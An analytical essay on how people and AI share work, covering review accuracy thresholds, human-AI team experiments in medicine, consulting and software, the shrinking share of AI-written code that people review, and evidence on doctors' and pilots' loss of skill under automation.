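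Gans, one of the Toronto economists who defended automation in 2023, attacks the definition of pro-worker AI in *wtf is pro worker ai*. Expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people tends to lower its price. Under the definition, then, a technology that helps novices do expert work is not clearly good for workers. Gans replies that universal education has the same effect. Teaching everyone to read ended the premium that literate people had earned, but nobody calls schools anti-worker. He also doubts that anyone can predict which category a tool will fall into.

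Gans is right that high pay for a skill and wide access to it are different goals, and the definition favours the first. His objection has less force against the narrower claim that society needs people who can still do the work when the AI can't. Pay is a poor guide to that need. Being able to read earns little extra pay because almost everyone can do it, but society would be in trouble if people stopped learning how.

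### Which tasks the machine takes

The history of office computing suggests that automation can raise the value of expertise as well as lower it. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work was taken over by computers. Software did the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with the harder reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% over about four decades, while employment fell by 32%. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13%, while employment grew by 175%.

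Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task needed by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's requirements rose by one standard deviation on this measure, its wages rose by 18%. Fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did could charge more.

Accounting clerks did well because machines took over some of their tasks completely, which complicates the case for keeping people involved in everything. It also matters whose welfare counts. Multiplying the changes in wages and employment shows that accounting clerks as a group earned about 5% less than before, while inventory clerks as a group earned about 140% more. An advocate of delegation could reasonably prefer the outcome for inventory clerks, since it gave work to many people who had not qualified for it before. The outcome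 for accounting clerks is clearly better for fallback skill, because those who remained were still doing the difficult part of the job.

### A forecast from August 2025

Autor and Manyika predicted that AI probably would not be ready to "jump the canyon" to full automation in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade. Just over a year later, that looks too cautious for some kinds of work. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its AI research that Claude led under supervision rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within six months. An employer who assumed in 2025 that AI could only assist programmers until the 2030s would have had to change plans within months.

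A defender of the forecast can still point to the difference between capability and reliability. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete the whole job without a mistake only 82% of the time, or 98% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99.9%. In MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, Thompson says the cost of improving accuracy rises steeply between 80% and 90% and even more steeply between 90% and 99%. He thinks many businesses set out to automate fully and then find that they can't afford it. But this obstacle depends on prices, which may fall.

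Another defence is that a job contains more than the tasks on which people test AI. Brynjolfsson recalls a 2018 study of 950 occupations, which he carried out with two colleagues. It found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations, but not all of the tasks in any of them. A radiologist, for example, had twenty-six tasks besides reading mammograms, including comforting worried patients. The study predates today's AI, which may now be able to do every task in some occupations. Even if the finding still holds, it is a stronger reason to expect radiologists to keep their jobs than to keep their skills. A hospital could hand the reading of scans to AI, keep the radiologist for the other twenty-six tasks, and ten years later have nobody who can read a scan.

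Autor and Manyika expect that AI may one day relieve people of driving altogether, and that it may do better at some diagnostic work on its own. But they oppose automation that takes over a whole job when it is ready for only some of the tasks, and few advocates of delegation would defend that either. The two sides disagree over who should bear the burden of proof while nobody yet knows how reliable a system is. Autor and Manyika would keep the expert at work until the system has been shown to fail safely. The main drawback of that policy is delay if the system was already ready.

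### When a copilot stops being one

Choosing a collaborative tool doesn't guarantee that people will keep collaborating with it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners that suggests how to remove a grease stain and uses a camera to check that the work is finished. They compare it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology but that their makers had very different intentions. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the Companion to control workers.

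A copilot can also gradually become an autopilot even if nobody's intentions change. Suppose the imaginary Assistant for aircraft mechanics recommends the right test 90% of the time in its first year and 99.5% in its third. A mechanic who works out each fault independently will find that one recommendation in ten is wrong at first, and later only one in 200, but the work will take just as long. Mechanics who just agree will finish sooner, and the airline may notice that less experienced recruits can agree just as fast. The output is still labelled a recommendation, but the mechanic now only carries out instructions, as with the Automator. Experts' own work may even contribute to this change, since Schneider's tool learned from reports that engineers used to write themselves.

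A head-up display can't drift in this way because it can't fly the plane. An AI that can draft a repair plan can usually issue one too, so the employer has to set any limit. The airline could, for instance, make mechanics record their own diagnosis before they see the Assistant's. That would keep them practising, but it would add time to every repair, and in 199 cases out of 200 the airline would see no benefit that month.

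## Whether a human reviewer makes the result better or worse

A mechanic who checks an AI's recommendations can overrule correct ones as well as wrong ones, so adding a reviewer doesn't automatically make the work more accurate. The effect depends on how often the AI errs, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer changes something that was already correct.

### The accuracy threshold

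As in the rule for when review pays, *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review turns *e* × *d* of all outputs from wrong to right, and (1 − *e*) × *f* from right to wrong. It raises accuracy only if the first quantity is larger, which happens when

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*).

Suppose the reviewer fixes 60% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. The threshold is then 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. This reviewer barely improves the output of an AI that is right 95% of the time, and worsens the output of one that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 outputs from the more accurate AI, the reviewer fixes six of the ten errors but introduces about 30 new ones. The last column of the table shows a reviewer who fixes just as many errors but spoils only 0.3% of correct outputs.

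| Accuracy of the AI alone | After review, if the reviewer spoils 3% | After review, if the reviewer spoils 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| 99% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *f* to *d*, so halving the number of good outputs spoiled helps as much as doubling the number of errors caught. Since nobody can catch more than 100% of errors, review of a nearly perfect AI is useful only if the reviewer almost never spoils a good output. That is realistic when anyone can confirm an error once it is pointed out, as with a column that doesn't add up or a program that crashes, but much less so when the reviewer has to interpret a faint shadow on an X-ray.

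The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an AI error does ten times as much harm as an error the reviewer introduces, the threshold falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. Reviewing the 99%-accurate AI would then make sense, even though more outputs would end up wrong. The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but people may check less carefully as a system improves, and a reviewer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy.

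### What experiments find on average

In most experiments on this question, people see an AI's suggestion and make the final decision themselves. These are copilot arrangements, but the same arithmetic applies, because the person can reject a right suggestion or a wrong one. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

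People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). When participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results were of this kind, too few to rule out no gain, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant.

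The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered even more. The two together did better than either alone when the person was more skilled (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with two tests in which the AI alone was 73% accurate. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so out of every 100 photographs they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. If they corrected nine of its 27 errors, for example, they must also have changed 13 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones.

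Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone is a strict test, since an employer may not know in advance which is better. A hospital that cannot legally let AI decide alone should care more about the comparison with doctors working alone, where AI helps. But the strict test is right for an employer who can choose between keeping a human reviewer and delegating fully to AI.

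Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

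In the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those on sale today. Stronger models could help people more, but they would also outperform the person making the final decision more often, and the earlier experiments found losses in those cases.

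### Why doctors lose the AI's advantage

The radiology experiment that Autor and Manyika cite shows how experts can have useful knowledge and still gain nothing from AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a 2019 AI image classifier, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored every reading against a standard set by five experienced chest radiologists.

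The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The radiologists did have something to add, because they were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

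Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they double counted evidence by treating the prediction as independent of their own reading when both came largely from the same image. Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and that a faint shadow on one patient's image leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 70% chance of it. If both estimates rely on the same shadow, the right answer is still 70%, but a radiologist who treats them as independent will arrive at about 84%. In the researchers' model, giving the AI's prediction too little weight only reduces its benefit, while double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI.

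Their recommended system sends most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. They calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance if radiologists correctly combined their own reading with the AI's answer, so training might change the recommendation. The AI gave only probabilities, and a system that explained which part of the image it relied on might make double counting easier to avoid.

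Physicians using a chatbot fell even further short of what the AI scored alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, along with their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without it, an estimated difference of two percentage points with a plausible range of −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

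The scores are weaker evidence for removing the doctor than they appear to be. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis, and Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify unsupervised diagnosis. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes quickly and thoroughly. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while many of the physicians had hardly used a chatbot before. Poor prompting might explain the gap, or doctors might have rejected good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

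The same model did help physicians with open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 physicians in which those who had GPT-4 scored higher on such questions than those who didn't. This fits the difference between deciding and creating, since a doctor planning treatment can add a good idea from the AI without giving up any of their own.

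### Combining answers without a reviewer

People and AI can also work on the same case independently. A 2025 study in *PNAS* combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models, across 2,133 written medical cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the mixed groups were significantly more accurate than physicians or AI systems alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* adds that groups of AI models outperformed 85% of individual diagnosticians, but physicians often knew the answer in cases where the AI failed completely.

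This finding is consistent with the results for single doctors, because no physician in the study could overrule an AI. Each diagnosis was only one contribution to a combined answer. An invented example shows why combining judgments helps. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. If one doctor's objection is enough to replace the AI's answer, and the replacement is right whenever the AI was wrong, review raises accuracy only if the AI errs more than 14% of the time. Now suppose three doctors judge independently and the answer changes only if at least two object. They catch 65% of the errors and spoil only 2.8% of the correct answers, so review raises accuracy if the AI errs more than about 4% of the time.

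The improvement would be smaller if the doctors tended to make the same mistakes, and the arrangement takes three doctors' time. Analytik News notes that the study also used only written cases, not real patients. The study is good evidence for collecting independent opinions on difficult, expensive decisions, but it doesn't support having one busy person sign off an AI's diagnosis.

### Knowing which tasks the AI can do

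People also have to judge whether a task is within the AI's abilities. In the September 2023 working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 small tasks around developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work of 40% higher quality.

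The researchers designed another task so that the AI would fail at it. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a business problem. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. On average, access to GPT-4 reduced the likelihood of a correct answer by 19 percentage points.

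A current model might well solve that problem, so the experiment is out of date as a guide to what AI can't do, but its finding about people may last longer. The consultants were capable of solving the problem, since most of those working without AI did so, but many of those with GPT-4 did not recognise that its answer was wrong. As models improve, people will still have to work out where AI fails, which may be harder if failures become rarer and less obvious.

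### How much of the gain survives review

Even when review improves the work, it limits how much gets finished. Suppose programmers spend four hours writing each change and one hour reviewing a colleague's. In a 40-hour week, each completes eight changes. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, each completes 20, but reviewing takes up half the week instead of a fifth. If writing took no time at all, each could complete at most 40 changes and would spend the whole week reviewing.

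Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this kind of limit with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They followed three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools' combined effect shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing a product.

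| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that the substitutability between AI's output and human effort, σ in Jones and Tonetti's formula, is only 0.25, which gives an exponent of one third. If writing code made up half the cost of software and became free and unlimited, total output would then rise by only 26%. This is close to the 30% rise in releases, though the comparison is rough because the formula ignores the sequence of stages that Demirer and colleagues model.

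Review accounts for only part of that shrinkage. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and find users, and a release may contain more new features than it used to. The researchers found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in any of them. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

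He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, a period that included the arrival of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Their cautious estimate of AI's own contribution, which excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a factor of 1.46.

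The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

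Quality did not visibly collapse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. An advocate of delegation could reasonably infer that much of the abandoned review had done little to improve quality. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

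Human review is also limited elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, although this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from developers who ran fleets of AI agents, down from about 50% in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in a set of open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Projects also approved these requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members.

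These figures make it hard to claim that companies can get the full speed of AI without losing some of the protection of human review, because some of the speed they report comes from reviewing less. A company that restored its old standard of review would have to give up part of the added speed or move many more of its staff into reviewing.

### Choosing an arrangement

On accuracy alone, a copilot arrangement is the better choice when the person is clearly better than the AI at the task and can easily recognise the AI's mistakes, as was true of identifying birds. It also suits much open-ended work, where people can take the useful parts of a draft and discard the rest. The evidence for this is thinner, though, and the advantage may shrink as AI gets better at producing a finished piece alone.

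Autopilot without routine review is better when the AI is clearly more accurate than the available reviewers and they can't reliably tell its good answers from its bad ones. Their review would take time and make the results worse. It may still be worth having people check for a few serious, recognisable errors, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic, if they leave everything else alone. This keeps *f* low and focuses their effort on the most harmful mistakes.

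Many jobs contain cases of both kinds, so a single rule for the whole job won't suit all of them. The best arrangement in the radiology experiment gave some cases entirely to the AI and others entirely to a person. *AutoAnalysis* found better joint results in experiments where people and AI divided the work than in those where they didn't, but cautions that this comparison does not establish a cause. Dividing the work well requires either an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy or an employer with enough records to know which cases the AI gets wrong.

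Few employers know the values of *e*, *d* and *f* for their own reviewers. They could estimate them by saving the AI's original answers, comparing them with the reviewed versions, and asking an independent expert to judge a sample, including cases the reviewer didn't change. If the AI is very accurate, the sample has to be large, because a thousand outputs from a 99%-accurate system contain only about ten errors. If the reviewer caught six of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. The same sample contains about 990 correct outputs, so the employer would learn much sooner how often the reviewer spoils good work.

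## Whether experienced workers lose their skill

A reviewer who catches 60% of an AI's errors this year may catch fewer next year, because the AI now does much of the work that kept the reviewer in practice. The best evidence on whether this happens to experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

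AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor works. The AI is a copilot because the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. It takes over only part of the task of spotting growths, so any loss of skill would probably be smaller than under autopilot. Hospitals can switch the AI off, which lets researchers see how well doctors perform without it.

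### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell at every centre, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

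The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. The later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which could strongly affect detection.

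The examinations done with AI provide a partial check. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), also below the earlier 28.4%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 randomised trials, estimates that the device used in Poland raises detection by about 26%. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. AI often helps less in ordinary practice than in trials, but under those conditions the rate should have stayed near 28% even if the device hadn't helped at all.

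Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. The cause could be different patients, a heavier workload or a real loss of skill. A loss of skill could lower detection even when doctors use the AI, because the AI can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to bring the whole bowel wall into view.

The fall was also concentrated in a few people. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

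If using AI does make doctors worse at working without it, randomised trials may exaggerate how much AI helps, because they compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors. In Poland, a comparison made only after AI was introduced would have shown detection rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, although both rates were below the rate before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that this argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

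### Norway, Japan and the American veterans' hospitals

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six ended higher than they started and three ended lower. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI and showed no lasting loss without it.

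This is reassuring, but less so than the averages suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall, to about 23%, to a rise, to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also gave these six doctors no measurable benefit while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software, and some participants found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore a tool keep doing the work themselves, so they have little reason to lose skill.

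The two studies also differed in how the doctors were using AI. The Polish doctors worked without it on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss could disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection, even though they were still using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked the doctors' detection rates over time. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in the rooms without AI. Those who had started lower stayed about the same.

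Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. In this design, a doctor who gained three points with AI would count as a success, even if they would have gained five without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system.

The Japanese data also raise doubts about using the detection rate to measure skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one, so it could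 stay level while doctors got worse at finding dangerous growths, or fall while they remained good at it. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI was almost identical before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063), although the doctors found too few for a firm conclusion.

The largest of these studies, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), tested whether having the AI helps patients at all. It covered 139 facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration, 42 of which were randomly selected to receive AI devices. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those 42 and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the facilities without the devices. Even doctors who had started above 65% improved, according to GI & Hepatology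 News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But in a trial of 1,356 people, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was no worse than unaided examination overall but did not clearly improve on it.

The veterans' study can't show whether doctors lost skill, because its records don't identify which examinations used the device. It does show what hospitals would give up by avoiding AI to protect skill. Suppose the fall in Poland is entirely real, so that detection is six points lower whenever the AI is off, and that the device adds the veterans' 4.9 points whenever it is on. The loss would cancel out the gain only if the AI were off for about 45% of examinations. A hospital whose device fails for a few days a year would still find far more adenomas than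 it did before using AI.

That calculation mixes two very different groups of patients, and it covers only growths the AI can find. The device made no difference to the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. Doctors have to find many of these themselves even when the AI is on, so an employer can depend on their unaided skill every day, even if the AI never has an outage.

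### Lost ability or lost attention

Doctors with decades of practice would be unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma, which counts against a true loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues use a similar argument to defend their result, saying that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons unrelated to AI. Their own explanation is closer to a loss of attention. They suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

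Two earlier experiments that they cite support this. In one, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking polyps. In the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows that anyone had become unable to do the work. But if a doctor misses a growth because they didn't look at that part of the image, their ability to recognise it doesn't help the patient.

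The distinction matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy, because attention might recover within days if the doctor knows that nobody else is looking, while a lost ability has to be learned again. The Norwegian result fits a loss of attention better than a loss of ability, though it also fits no loss at all. An ability that had decayed over months of AI use would probably not have come back as soon as the AI was removed.

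In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), doctors at a Rotterdam hospital and their co-authors discuss the Polish study and prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel or telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

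This explanation is plausible, but the Polish results show little sign of the benefit. If the doctors had redirected their effort usefully, detection with AI should have risen above the old rate, or they should have found more advanced adenomas, but neither happened. In a reply published with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers describe their own study as a way of generating hypotheses, which is fair, and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

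### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and its researchers have tested different skills separately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites 2014 simulator research by Casner and others on airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. So a pilot may still be able to hold a steady course by hand but struggle to keep track of where the plane is and work out what to do next.

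This finding complicates the usual picture of a rusty pilot who has lost the feel of the controls. It is also more relevant to office work than a loss of manual skill would be, because it raises the question of whether a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts still notices a missing clause.

Long experience seems to protect skill less than recent practice does. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach, which meant following a set path down to the runway by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flying experience or the time since flight school. In 2010, Ebbatson and others found a similar link between recent flying and manual handling. On this evidence, an employer can't assume that a veteran who has spent the past few years monitoring a system will be the best person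 to take over when it fails.

Neither result proves that practice made the difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann selected their pilots at random but did not randomly assign how much each one practised. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, or because they fly shorter routes with more landings. A firmer test would assign some pilots to more manual flying and compare them with the others a year later. Still, the pilot studies and the Polish study have different weaknesses, so together they are harder to dismiss than either one alone.

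### How fast skills fade and how they return

Gan and Gan also summarise research on skills in general. A 1998 review by Arthur and others found that people lose skills they don't use, and that skills involving thought or accuracy fade faster than physical ones. A 2020 review of safety-critical jobs by Vlasblom and others found that retention depends on how thorough the initial training was, how often people practise or take refresher courses, and how complex the task is. The pattern matches Casner's results with pilots. It is discouraging for most of the work that employers now give to AI, since reading code, scans and contracts depends almost entirely on thought and accuracy.

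No general rate of decay follows from this. A surgeon, an auditor and a programmer will lose different skills at different speeds, and an employer would have to measure its own staff to find out. But a simple formula shows why the rate matters. Let *K* be the skill a team has today, δ the share it loses in each period without practice, *n* the number of periods before new training takes effect, and *R* the least skill the team needs in an emergency. If retraining starts as soon as the AI fails, the team stays above the minimum only if

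*K* × (1 − δ)^(*n* − 1) ≥ *R*.

Gan and Gan give the example of a team that loses 10% of its skill each period and needs four periods for training to take effect. The team goes through three rounds of loss in that time, so it must start with about 1.37 times the minimum skill. If it loses 20% each period, it must start with about 1.95 times the minimum. A team that keeps exactly enough skill for an emergency will therefore fall short during a long one.

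Much less is known about recovery. Gan and Gan say that none of the evidence they review isolates how long effective training takes to restore an ability. The Norwegian trial started its last phase only after the AI was no longer in use, so it can't show how quickly any loss reversed. Relearning a skill may well be faster than learning it the first time, but that should be tested before an emergency plan relies on it.

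A numerical example from the same paper shows what could happen in the meantime by comparing organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality. The one with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it has let routine practice lapse, and its staff catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. Staff at an organisation with a weaker checker have stayed in practice and catch 75%. Once retraining begins, the gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. In this example, an average over the whole outage would be misleading because most of the harm comes at the start, before retraining has had time to help. The exact figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real workers.

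Staff who are out of practice can partly make up for this by being more suspicious. In the example, if they accept false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%. During an outage, a hospital could tell doctors to order a second reading whenever they are in doubt. This would mean extra work and some needless worry for patients, which may be tolerable for a week but not for a year.

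### Rules that require practice

Regulations in some industries require workers to keep their skills in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter (56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time worker's quarter). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. Every operator must also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

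The requirement to practise abnormal events matters because a quiet shift gives an operator little practice at handling an emergency. Bainbridge's point about people who watch a plant run itself applies even to those who do so for the full 60 hours. The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, while the simulator and the annual test cover situations they may never meet at work.

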